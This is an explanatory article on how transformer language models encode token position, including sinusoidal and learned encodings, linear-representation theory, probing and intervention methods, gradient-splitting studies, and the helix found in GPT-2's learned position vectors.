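# Linear and helical encodings of token position in transformers

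## How a transformer tells the order of its tokens

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a type of neural network that processes sequences, for machine translation. Transformers have since become the standard design for language models. A transformer language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns, from large amounts of text, to predict the next token. It isn't trained to report a token's position (its index in the input, counted from 0), but researchers can determine position from the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and prediction. In some models, those activations trace a helix as position increases.

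It is less clear why position takes such a regular form. This form may help attention, the mechanism through which tokens exchange information, or it may result from how the model produces its output. The architecture may also generate it whether or not any later computation uses it.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers from a learned table. Vaswani and colleagues used 512 numbers per token; large models use many more. Each layer then adds to every token's vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel between layers. A layer reads from the stream through a linear map, in which each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers, and writes to it by addition. What one layer writes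 stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so information about position added before the first layer can remain available many layers later.

Each layer contains several attention heads, eight in the original model. A head applies three linear maps to the residual stream of every token and obtains a query, a key and a value, each a shorter vector (64 numbers in the original). To update the token at position i, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token j. This is the attention score of i for j. The head divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of a query, because dot products of long vectors tend to be large and large scores make training slow. A function called softmax then exponentiates the results and divides by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of 0.67, 0.24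 and 0.09. The head's output is the sum of the values under these weights, and one more linear map carries it back into the residual stream. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices, the formula is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Language models add a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Without it, a model in training could attend to the token it has to predict. The implementation replaces the score of each later token with minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero. If the third token in the example above were a later token, the other two would have weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

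After the heads, a feed-forward layer maps each token's vector to a wider one (2,048 numbers in the original transformer), sets the negative entries to zero and maps the result back to the original width. It processes each token separately with the same weights, so only attention can make the result for one token depend on another. Between these steps, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is an affine map (a linear map plus a constant vector) except for the division, because the divisor depends on the input. At the end of the network, a linear map called the unembedding turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

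### Attention without an order signal

If nothing marks word order, an attention head with no causal mask gives "dog" the same update in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". The score of "dog" for "bites" depends only on the vectors for those two words, which are the same in both sentences. The other scores match too, so the attention weights and the weighted sum are also the same. The feed-forward layer processes each token separately, so the next layer receives the same vectors in a different order.

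Cirrincione (2026), in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, formalizes this argument as a proof by induction over the layers, which shows that permuting the input permutes the output in the same way and changes nothing else. This property is called permutation equivariance. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) concludes from it that attention without positional information computes a function of a set that may contain repeated tokens, not of a sequence.

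Cirrincione states the theorem too broadly, for any transformer that lacks a positional signal. The proof requires the attention scores to be reordered along with the tokens, but a causal mask stays fixed. Under the mask, "man" attends to all three words in "dog bites man" but only to itself in "man bites dog", so its updates generally differ. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) states this exception and asks whether masked models need a positional encoding at all (any device that supplies the order of the tokens).

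Methods for encoding position differ mainly in where they act. Sinusoidal encoding adds a fixed vector of sines and cosines to each token's vector at the input. OpenAI's GPT-2 instead learns a vector for each position. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) writes the input at position i as eᵢ + pᵢ, the token vector plus the position vector. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to position and adds nothing to the residual stream. A researcher at the trading firm Jane Street calls it the most popular scheme. Some models have no positional encoding and rely on the causal mask for information about order.

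Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, notes that a table of learned position vectors ends at a maximum length. The table has no reliable vectors for positions not seen in training. A formula gives a vector for any position, but that alone does not make a model work on longer texts.

### The sinusoidal encoding

For a token at position t and a model with d numbers per token, Vaswani and colleagues fill the position vector in pairs. Pair i, counted from 0, contains

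sin(ωᵢt) and cos(ωᵢt), with ωᵢ = 1 / 10000^(2i/d).

Each sine-cosine pair is a point that moves around a circle at its own speed as the position t increases. Li compares the pairs to clocks. With d = 8 there are four pairs, which turn by 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per position, so the fastest completes a circle in about 6.3 positions and the slowest in about 6,283. The fastest clock distinguishes neighbouring positions but soon repeats, and the slower ones distinguish positions that look alike on it.

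Moving k places along the sequence has the same effect on this vector wherever the move begins. The addition formulas of trigonometry give, for one pair,

sin(ω(t + k)) = cos(ωk) · sin(ωt) + sin(ωk) · cos(ωt)
cos(ω(t + k)) = −sin(ωk) · sin(ωt) + cos(ωk) · cos(ωt)

On the right-hand side, t appears only in the old pair of values. The four coefficients depend only on ω and k, and they form the matrix of a rotation by the angle ωk. The full vector needs one such 2 × 2 block per pair, placed along the diagonal of a larger matrix, as Denk shows step by step in *Linear Relationships in the Transformer’s Positional Encoding*. Both members of the pair are necessary because a sine wave passes through zero both when rising and when falling, so its current value alone does not determine its next one. *Observable- and Positional-Encoding-Dependent Symmetry Readout from Neural Network Weights* (2026)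 proves the same result for three encodings of spatial coordinates, where translating the point multiplies the encoding by a fixed block-diagonal matrix.

Vaswani and colleagues chose sinusoids because they hypothesised that this rotation property would help a model attend by relative position. The dot product of two sinusoidal vectors depends only on the distance between their positions, since each pair contributes the cosine of ω times that distance. But an attention head compares learned maps of token and position together, the queries and keys, rather than the encodings themselves, so training still has to find the useful structure. When the same team replaced the sinusoids with learned vectors, translation quality was nearly identical. The experiment therefore gave no sign that the model needed the rotation property built in.

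### Three meanings of "linear"

Interpretability researchers often start from the linear representation hypothesis, which is roughly that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that this is a family of claims and that different methods implicitly test different ones. For position, it helps to distinguish three of them.

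The simplest encoding of position is linear growth along one direction. There is a vector u whose dot product with the activation at position t is approximately a·t + b, for constants a and b. The activations may curve in other directions, provided that their component along u grows at a steady rate.

A weaker claim is that the value can be read out linearly from a small subspace. A linear map applied to a few dimensions of the activation recovers the value, but its output may be several numbers instead of one. For example, if the activations are eight points spaced evenly around a circle, no direction in the plane increases from each point to the next all the way around. But a linear map can compute an activation's dot product with each of the eight points, and the largest dot product always identifies the right point. Chris Olah acknowledged in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that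 an earlier definition of linear representation had combined two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He judged mathematical linearity more important.

The remaining claim concerns movement. A shift of position acts as a fixed map if, for every step k, there are a matrix Aₖ and a vector bₖ such that

x(t + k) = Aₖ x(t) + bₖ

for all starting points t, where x(t) is the activation at position t.

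All three claims hold for points on a straight line, since a shift adds a constant vector. Other encodings can satisfy some of the claims without the others. If one coordinate equals t and another varies irregularly, the encoding grows along a direction but has no fixed map for shifts. A single rotating clock has fixed shift maps but no lasting growth. The full sinusoidal encoding also grows almost linearly along a direction over a short text, because its slowest clock barely turns. For the first few hundred positions, sin(0.001t) stays close to 0.001t, though every coordinate eventually oscillates.

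Requiring a fixed map for each shift in position limits the possible encodings. The Jane Street analysis covers the maps a positional encoding may apply to queries and keys. It assumes that shifting by one amount and then another equals shifting by the sum, and that the maps vary continuously with the shift. Only rotations, exponential growth or decay, polynomial terms, and combinations of these meet both assumptions. In the simplest polynomial case, a value increases by a constant amount at each step, like the location of a hockey puck sliding without friction. This shift is an affine map on the value alone, and a linear map on a vector that also contains a constant entry.

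### A worked helix

Combining one rotation with one steady rise gives a helix. Let the vector for position t be

p(t) = (cos 45t°, sin 45t°, 0.1t).

The first two coordinates go round a circle in steps of 45°, and the third climbs by 0.1 per position.

| Position t | cos 45t° | sin 45t° | 0.1t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.3 |
| 5 | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0.5 |
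| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

Moving from position 2 to position 5 turns the point by 135° and raises it by 0.3. The same turn and rise lead from position 0 to position 3 and from 5 to 8, so a shift by three places is one fixed affine map. The third coordinate alone gives the position linearly, since t is ten times its value. The circle alone does not determine the position, because it repeats every 8 positions and so places 2 and 10 at the same point.

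The third coordinate already gives t, but the circle helps distinguish positions when the activations contain noise. Neighbouring positions differ by only 0.1 in the third coordinate but lie 0.77 apart on the circle, so an error of 0.1 could confuse them in the third coordinate but would hardly matter in the other two. Positions a full turn apart coincide on the circle but differ by 0.8 in the third coordinate. The helix uses three dimensions to keep both kinds of pair well separated.

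It also shows why a direction that can be used to read a value may be useless for changing it, a distinction Yao and colleagues draw. The readout direction here is vertical, but the step from position 2 to position 3 is (−0.71, −0.29, 0.1), which is mostly horizontal. Adding this step to position 5 gives (−1.41, −1, 0.6), whereas position 6 is at (0, −1, 0.6), so the result has the right height but the wrong horizontal position.

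Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted a linear term plus cosines and sines with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 to the way three language models represent numbers. The resulting helix encodes a number's value, whereas GPT-2's learned position vectors form a helix that encodes each token's position in the text.

### What probes can and cannot show

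Most evidence about position in activations comes from probes, which are small models trained to predict some property from the activations of a larger model whose weights stay fixed. A linear probe can only multiply the activation by a matrix and add a constant, while a non-linear probe, usually a small neural network, can also compute curved functions. From the circle in the worked example, a non-linear probe can recover the angle and, from that, the place within the turn. The best linear probe that outputs t as a single number accounts for 65% of the variance in t over the first eight positions, but less than 1% over the first eighty. With the third coordinate restored, a linear probe can recover t exactly at any length.

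The outcome therefore depends on the model, the range of positions and the form of the answer. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) ask that claims of linear representation specify the model, the place in the network, the feature and the data. They count a feature as linearly represented if a linear map plus a constant predicts it within a stated error on that data, which is also a fair definition of "linearly decodable". They cite a transformer trained on games of Othello, in which linear probes for black and white discs reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that information is absent, because a linear probe may still find it under another description.

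A probe may succeed by learning the task itself instead of reading out what the network already represents. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the control tasks of John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who gave probes random labels that only memorisation could fit, then compared accuracy on the real and random labels. Linear probes tended to do much better on the real labels. Non-linear probes did well on both, which suggests that part of their success was memorisation. Belinkov also reports that probes extract a good deal of information from networks with random weights. This baseline is especially important for position, because the causal mask distinguishes early tokens from late ones before any training.

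Even a clean probing result doesn't show that the model uses what the probe found. Lee and colleagues separate the formation of a representation from its use. Only an intervention, which deliberately changes the activations and measures the effect on the output, can test use. In amnesic probing, Yanai Elazar and colleagues trained linear probes for properties such as part of speech, removed the directions they found and measured how much worse the model predicted words. Removing a property that a probe could decode accurately did not reliably cause a large loss. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) adds a condition from later work that the removal must be complete and leave unrelated information intact. Otherwise a drop in performance, or the lack of one, proves little.

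How well a probe can read information from a token does not always match how much that token affects the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers, which process patches of an image as tokens, as they counted objects. In the last layers, a probe could read the count accurately from the object patches, yet changing those patches did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the object patches influenced the answer, although the probe could barely read the count from them.

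Kantamneni and Tegmark's work on addition shows what stronger evidence looks like. They ran the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the residual stream at that number with a vector representing the right one, and recorded how much the output score of the correct answer rose. The score rose by 8.34 with the model's own vector for the right number, 7.21 with the fitted helix, 6.13 with a standard compression of the model's vector and 3.09 with a polynomial fit. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula was not simply flexible enough to fit anything. The helix did worse than the compressed vector on three of five further tasks, including integer division, so it may miss some structure.

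## Two explanations of linear features: the output layer and attention

An intervention such as Kantamneni and Tegmark's can show that a model uses a helix, but not why training stored the information in that form. Two explanations point to linear maps in the transformer. One concerns the unembedding, which is linear, so a feature that affects the next-token scores has to arrive there in linear form. The other concerns the linear maps that produce queries and keys, so a feature that steers attention has to be in a form that those maps can extract. The output-layer explanation is supported by theorems, though they concern concepts such as gender and language. The attention explanation is less formal but fits position more naturally.

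### Log-odds and shared directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, start from the last step of a language model. After the final layer, the model has one vector f(x) for the context x, and the unembedding holds one output vector g(y) for every possible next token y. The score of y is the dot product of the two, and the softmax gives

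p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Dividing the probability of "king" by that of "queen" cancels the sum, and taking the logarithm leaves

log [p(king | x) / p(queen | x)] = f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen)).

The log-odds between two next tokens are therefore always a linear function of the final vector. This follows from the formula even for an untrained model, so it explains little by itself. Gender is a linear feature only if the direction between "king" and "queen" agrees with the direction between "man" and "woman", and the theorems give conditions under which they do.

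Jiang and colleagues model language with binary concepts, such as male or female and royal or not royal. Every combination of values corresponds to a different token, so the next token determines the value of every concept. A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the next token may be "king" or "queen".

Their Theorem 3 concerns contexts that leave gender open. It assumes that the model gives the same log-odds of male over female in all of them, for every pair of tokens that differ only in gender. If male tokens are three times as likely, the log-odds are ln 3, or about 1.10, and every such context x satisfies

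f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen)) = 1.10
f(x) · (g(man) − g(woman)) = 1.10.

Subtracting one line from the other shows that the gap between the two difference vectors has a dot product of zero with every context vector here. The difference vectors must therefore be identical except in directions orthogonal to all of these contexts. For example, if the context vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), a difference vector (a, b, c) must satisfy a = 1.10 and a + b = 1.10, so b is 0 and c can take any value. King minus queen could be (1.10, 0, 2) while man minus woman is (1.10, 0, −5). The theorem projects the differences onto the space that the contexts span, which removes the free part and leaves them parallel.

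The assumption holds if the concepts are statistically independent and the model has learned their probabilities. Real contexts often violate it, since the odds of a male noun differ between a sentence about a ruler and one about a nurse. Jiang and colleagues call the condition stringent. For dependent concepts, they prove only that the difference vectors lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

### Why gradient descent aligns the directions

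Theorem 4 replaces constant log-odds with a property of gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error (the loss). It uses contexts that settle the concept. After a sentence about a man, the correct probability of "queen" may be zero. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so training can always reduce the loss a little more by moving the scores of "king" and "queen" further apart. For the difference vector v = g(king) − g(queen), this part of the loss is

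exp(−v · f₁) + exp(v · f₀),

where f₁ is the vector of a context that fixes male and f₀ that of a context that fixes female. The theorem holds these two vectors constant and lets training change only the output vectors.

Let f₁ be (1, 1) and f₀ be (−1, 1), so the contexts differ in the first coordinate and agree in the second. For v = (a, b), the loss simplifies to 2e⁻ᵃ cosh b, which falls as a grows and, for any given a, is smallest at b = 0. Gradient descent therefore keeps increasing the first coordinate and shrinks the second towards zero. The vector for man minus woman has the same loss with the same two contexts, so its direction approaches the same limit from any starting point. In general, the limit is the direction that separates the two contexts by the widest margin, and the cosine between any two such difference vectors approaches 1.

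If training also changes the context vectors, and all the vectors start at right angles to each other and with equal length, the difference f₁ − f₀ comes to point the same way (Theorem 5). A concept then has the same direction in the final residual stream and the unembedding.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on simulated data with three to seven concepts and randomly drawn dependencies and probabilities. The average cosine between difference vectors for the same concept was between 0.97 and 1.00, although the log-odds were not guaranteed to be constant. In the language model LLaMA-2-7B, they compared context vectors for the same sentences in French and Spanish. The French–Spanish difference aligned better with output-vector differences for related concepts than with those for unrelated ones. The cosines were lower than in the simulations, so the theorems describe a tendency in real models,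 probably alongside others.

### What the output probabilities leave undetermined

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) connects such directions to probing and steering. If the output vectors of all the pairs for a concept differ in the same direction, that direction works as a linear probe. It gives the log-odds of "queen" against "king", up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. Adding a corresponding direction among the context vectors to f(x) steers the model. This raises the probability of "queen" relative to "king" and leaves the odds between "king" and its French equivalent "roi" unchanged.

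Park and colleagues also prove that multiplying every output vector by an invertible matrix A and every context vector by the inverse transpose of A leaves all dot products unchanged. The probabilities, and therefore the training loss, also stay the same, so the loss does not fix lengths and angles in the final layer. A round helix there could be stretched into a flat one, with a matching change to the unembedding, without changing the model's predictions.

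The output layer may explain why a linear map can recover position, but its formula doesn't explain why the encoding would be circular. Jiang and colleagues argue that gradient descent is biased toward some of the equivalent arrangements, particularly those that place unrelated concepts nearly at right angles. Their argument is also about binary concepts.

### Where position departs from the assumptions

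Position in a text takes hundreds or thousands of ordered values. The theorems don't explain why a model would represent these values along a line or a helix. Even if one splits position into binary questions, such as whether a token comes after position 50, and looks for a direction for each, the theorems don't relate the direction for position 50 to the one for position 51. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework to concepts with no natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal, but these categories have no order, unlike positions.

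A more serious difficulty is that the next token doesn't reveal the position. Both theoretical accounts of binary concepts assume that the output reveals the concept, as "queen" reveals gender, but a word like "of" can occur anywhere in a text. Their derivations also start from two tokens that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen", and no two tokens differ only in position.

The theorems also apply only to the vector immediately before the unembedding. Lee and colleagues stress this limit in their survey because other researchers cite the results to support claims about earlier layers. GPT-2 adds its position vectors before the first layer. Those vectors can persist to the last layer, but a requirement there doesn't determine the form of a feature in the middle layers.

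The experiments in the survey also suggest that the last layer is not the source of linear features. Linear probing and steering usually work best in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, both worked best at layer 15 for features such as truthfulness and refusal. Studies that reported non-linear representations most often found them at the last layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem.

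### How position can affect the next token

The output layer could still explain linear position features despite these objections, because a feature can influence a prediction without being predicted itself. Many texts open with a title, a date or a stock phrase such as "Once upon a time", so the odds of certain tokens may be higher near position 0. By the log-odds formula, any such effect requires the final vectors at different positions to differ along g(y) − g(y′) for some pair of tokens. Whatever influence position has on the predictions must therefore be linearly present at the last layer.

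The form of that influence limits what a probe could find there. Suppose the log-odds of a capitalised word over a lower-case one are 2 at position 0, 1 at position 1 and 0 from position 2 onwards. Along the corresponding direction, the final vectors of the first two tokens differ from the rest, but those at positions 200 and 300 are the same. For the component along this direction to grow linearly over hundreds of positions, the log-odds would have to change steadily over the same range.

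Uncertainty is more likely to produce a gradual effect. A model that has read three tokens should usually spread its probabilities more widely than one that has read three hundred. But additional context tends to help less and less, so this effect should flatten out as the text gets longer. If each training sequence starts at a random point in a longer document, position 0 is usually not the start of the document, and position is a poor guide to the content. The output-layer explanation therefore gives a model some reason to represent position near the start of a text, but less reason further on.

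### What attention needs from position

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the maps behind queries and keys as two matrices, W_Q and W_K. With the residual stream of each token written as a column vector x, the score of token i for token j, before scaling, is

xᵢᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼ.

For an attention head's scores to depend on position, its query and key matrices must be able to extract position from their input. If they cannot, an earlier feed-forward layer has to convert the information, which uses capacity and pushes any head that needs it to a later layer. Training should therefore favour storing position in a form that a linear map can read.

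This argument is based on efficiency and isn't backed by theorems like those for the output layer. Lee and colleagues trace the general idea, that networks favor information they can retrieve efficiently, to a 2023 note by Tom Henighan and Chris Olah. They regard the idea as largely speculative.

The argument gives no reason to prefer a single direction, and a single direction is not enough for some tasks, such as attending to the previous token. If the residual stream encodes position t only as the number t along one direction, plus a constant, then for a fixed query, an attention head's score is a linear function of the earlier token's position j. The score is therefore highest at one end of the allowed range, either at position 0 or at the querying token itself. The head can give higher scores to early or recent tokens, but its score cannot peak at the previous token.

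A circle combined with a rising coordinate lets a head find the previous token with linear maps alone, at least over the first few turns. In the worked helix, the first two coordinates turn by 45° per position. If a head's matrices turn the key by one further step, the score between a query at position i and a key at position j is cos(45° · (i − j − 1)). The score is 1 for the previous token, 0.71 for the querying token and the token two places back, and 1 again nine places back, after a full turn. The rising third coordinate breaks this tie. If the query gives it a constant weight of 0.5, the token nine places back scores 0.4 less than the previous token.

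An attention head uses the same matrices at every position, so this works only if a step from position 3 to 4 has the same effect on the head as a step from 30 to 31. This requirement resembles the symmetry explanation of helices, which starts from the idea that attention should depend on the distance between tokens.

### Linear readers elsewhere in the network

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, attempt a more general account of features that pass through linear maps, namely the unembedding and the maps an attention head uses to copy information from one token to another. They prove that a feature recovered through such a map occupies the same subspace in every context, because if the map computes w · h from an activation h, two activations with the same result can differ only in directions perpendicular to w.

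But the theorem covers only features that, by definition, a linear map can recover. It therefore describes a consequence of linear readability and does not show that a transformer must make position linearly readable. It also allows a feature with K values to occupy up to K − 1 dimensions, or 999 for 1,000 positions.

Their experiment is more informative. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced the unembedding with a small neural network. In one run, the model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In other runs, the numbers formed a circular arrangement, and the linear probe succeeded too. A model with a non-linear output layer can evidently solve the task without linear structure, but that structure can still form. This supports the broader idea that reading information linearly encourages a model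 to store it linearly, at least for the answer that the model has to output.

Saurez and colleagues warn that queries and keys may not follow the same rule. For a fixed query, the attention score is a linear function of the earlier token's vector, but the direction that matters changes with the query. Attention can therefore use a whole subspace of positional information without relying on any one direction in it. Saurez and colleagues leave open when such a subspace reduces to a single direction.

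Feed-forward layers also read their input linearly, because they apply a linear map before their non-linear step. If position grows along one direction, a unit can subtract 50 and set negative results to zero, so that it produces a signal only after position 50. Several such units can approximate almost any function of position. Linear storage is therefore as convenient for a feed-forward layer as for an attention head, and a successful probe on a layer's input does not show which of the two benefits.

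### Splitting the training signal

Another approach is to trace a feature to the errors that produced it during training. The loss at token i depends only on the prediction of the next token, yet models store information at token i that later predictions use. Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations. In pre-caching, later tokens attend to token i, and errors in the predictions made at those tokens send a training signal back through attention that adjusts the vector at i to improve those predictions. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that help predict the next token at i also happen to be useful for later predictions.

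To separate the two, they introduced myopic training, which blocks the gradient from the loss at one token to the residual stream of earlier tokens. Later tokens can still attend to earlier ones, but training no longer adjusts the earlier vectors to help them. They first tested it on an artificial task in which the model often had to add up the sines of ten earlier numbers. Ordinary models had a normalised loss between 0.003 and 0.096. Myopic models had a loss between 0.97 and 1.26, close to the 1.26 that comes from always answering zero.

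The difference was much smaller on natural language. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch and got a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could not use earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model did better than the ordinary one at the start of a sequence, where all its computation could go toward predicting the next token, but did worse as the text grew longer. In a separate series of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more in larger models.

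Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, apply this idea to individual features. For the residual stream at a given layer and token i, they split the gradient, the signal that tells training how to change the weights, into three parts that add up exactly to the whole:

- The direct part comes from the loss at token i and passes through that residual stream.
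- The pre-cached part comes from the losses at later tokens, which reach the same residual stream through attention.
- The shared part does not pass through that residual stream. It matters because the model uses the same weights at every token, so learning to compute a feature where it helps also produces it where it doesn't.

To measure how each part of the gradient affects a feature, Rofin and colleagues train a model, fit a linear probe for the feature, and then repeat the training run with the same starting weights and data. At each step, they calculate how far each part of the gradient moves the probe's output towards its value in the finished model. A part's influence is the sum of these movements over all steps.

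They first tested the reasoning on two small tasks in which a feature is useless for the first ten tokens and necessary afterwards. In Majority, the model reads ten random tokens and then has to continue with the most frequent one. In Conditioned Majority, it has to continue with the token that most often followed "A". This requires two steps of attention, because attention must first record at each token whether the previous one was "A" before a later head can find the tokens that followed "A".

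Ordinary models solved both tasks almost perfectly. Myopic models reached an accuracy of at least 0.96 on Majority but only 0.76 on Conditioned Majority. Their training did not reward storing information at early tokens that only later tokens would need. Models with no sharing between the two halves of the sequence, because each half had its own weights, still reached 1.00 on Conditioned Majority when pre-caching was possible. Probes for the useless features were least reliable in models that had neither pre-caching nor sharing.

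### Othello and the place in a story

Rofin and colleagues then applied the method to OthelloGPT, a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. They called a square useful in a board state if changing its owner would change the set of legal next moves, and useless otherwise. The 95% confidence intervals for each part's influence are below. Positive values mean that the part helped form the final representation.

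| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, yet the model still learns to represent them, mostly through the shared part. The same squares matter in other board states, and the model uses the same weights to compute them in both cases. The measurements come from one training run and the sixteen central squares, so the sizes of the intervals are less certain than the contrast between the columns. Similarly, a position feature may be present at a token where it doesn't help.

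One of their experiments is more closely related to token position. They trained four-layer models on simple children's stories and examined grammatical features and each token's place in the story, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end. Direct influence exceeded pre-cached influence in every layer for the grammatical features, but pre-cached influence was larger in layers 2 and 3 for place in the story.

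This feature is not position as defined in the previous section. The models read 64-token excerpts that began at random points, so the token at position 30 could come from almost any part of a story. The result shows that a quantity resembling position can develop because later tokens attend to it, but it does not show how a model represents position itself.

### One position vector, several readers

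Rofin and colleagues classify a training signal by the token whose prediction it comes from. The two explanations differ over whether the output layer or attention uses the feature. A single learned position vector in GPT-2 shows that these two distinctions don't match.

Take the vector p₅, which the model adds to whatever token stands at position 5. GPT-2 uses it nowhere else, so all its effects pass through the residual stream at position 5, and at the input layer its gradient has no shared part. In "The ruler of a kingdom is a", the token at position 5 is "is". The vector could prove useful in at least five ways:

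| What happens to p₅ | Part of the gradient | Where the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| A head at "is" uses p₅ in its query to find "kingdom", which improves the prediction after "is" | Direct | Query |
| A feed-forward layer at "is" uses p₅ to adjust the same prediction | Direct | Feed-forward layer |
| p₅ stays in the residual stream and changes the next-token scores after "is" | Direct | Unembedding |
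| A head at the final "a" finds "is" because its key contains p₅ | Pre-cached | Key |
| A head at the final "a" copies p₅ from "is", which changes the prediction after "a" | Pre-cached | Value |

The direct part includes both the clearest example of the output-layer explanation (third row) and a clear example of use by attention (first row), so a large direct influence on position would not favour either explanation. A small pre-cached influence would not be evidence against the attention explanation, because every query that improves the prediction at its own token belongs to the direct part.

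Myopic training has the same limitation, because it removes the signals in the last two rows but leaves the query untouched. In the GPT-2 experiment, the myopic model kept about 94% of the improvement that ordinary training gained from access to earlier tokens (the loss was 5.33 without that access, 3.40 with myopic training and 3.28 with ordinary training). Attention can evidently learn a great deal without pre-caching, so if a myopic model represented position linearly, attention could still be the reason.

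Rofin and colleagues also offer a shortcut for trained models too large to retrain. They remove a feature at one token and compare, as a ratio, the change in the predictions at later tokens with the change in the very next prediction. For position, this ratio would mix the readers in the same way.

A suitable test has to examine separately the components that use the position vector. One can remove the vector from the input to a head's queries and keys while leaving it in the input to the feed-forward layers and the unembedding, and then do the reverse. If the first change damages the model's predictions much more than the second, the model uses the vector mainly in attention. This would not prove that attention shaped the vector during training, but it would be much better evidence than a probe or a gradient split.

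### Predictions for the cases

In GPT-2, the output-layer explanation implies that position should align with differences between the output vectors of tokens whose odds depend on position, most strongly near the start of a text. The attention-use explanation implies that heads stop working properly without the position vectors in their queries and keys, and that position has a regular geometry from the first layer across all the positions the heads use.

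A model without positional encoding receives no position vectors, so if its attention heads depend on position, training should build a signal that their queries and keys can use. That signal should be present earlier in the network than those heads. Under the by-product explanation, the causal mask creates positional information whether or not the heads use it, so some of the signal should appear even in a network with random weights.

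Rotary models provide a sharper test of the attention-use explanation, because the rotation already gives attention the distance between two tokens. Their heads have less need for position in the residual stream, so the explanation predicts a weak linear signal there. Heads that need an absolute position, such as one that looks for the beginning of the text, would be exceptions, since the rotation supplies only distances. A strong signal across all positions that no head uses would count against the explanation.

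Vision transformers usually have no causal mask and don't predict the next token, so the by-product explanation and most of the output-layer argument in its original form don't apply to them. They still use attention, so a linear code for an image patch's row and column would fit the attention-use explanation. That code should again be weaker in models with rotary encoding.

Counting the characters in a line of text is different because the count helps to predict the next token, since a line break becomes more likely as the line fills up. Under both explanations, the model should therefore represent the count in a form that a linear map can use. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time and carry a single state forward, have no queries or keys in their basic form, but they still end in a linear output layer. If the output layer were enough to make position linear, recurrent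 networks should represent position linearly too.

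## The helix in GPT-2's learned position vectors

GPT-2 is a good test of whether training gives position a regular geometry, because nothing in its design imposes one. Its position table has one row for each of 1,024 possible positions. In GPT-2 small, each row contains 768 numbers, which training adjusts like any other weights. The loss doesn't reward similarity between neighbouring rows, and a table of unrelated directions would also give every position a distinct vector.

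GPT-2's learned position vectors form a smooth curve. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) credits the discovery to Adam Scherlis (2022) and Adam Yedidia (2023). Scherlis noticed that individual entries of the vectors rise and fall roughly like sine waves as position increases. Yedidia found that these waves together form a helix.

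### Three dimensions out of 768

Yedidia applied principal component analysis to GPT-2 small's position vectors. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The first three directions account for about 90% of the variance, compared with less than 2% expected for a same-sized table of independent random numbers. Plotted in these three dimensions, the vectors form a helix that runs in order from the early positions to the late ones.

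Yedidia repeated the analysis on nine models, four from OpenAI and five that a group at Stanford trained with the GPT-2 design. Eight showed a clear helix, but the curve for GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four OpenAI models, only loosely resembled one. The Stanford helices were shakier and had more loops, and three dimensions captured less of their variance. OpenAI and the Stanford group trained on different collections of web text, but Yedidia could not say whether that caused the difference.

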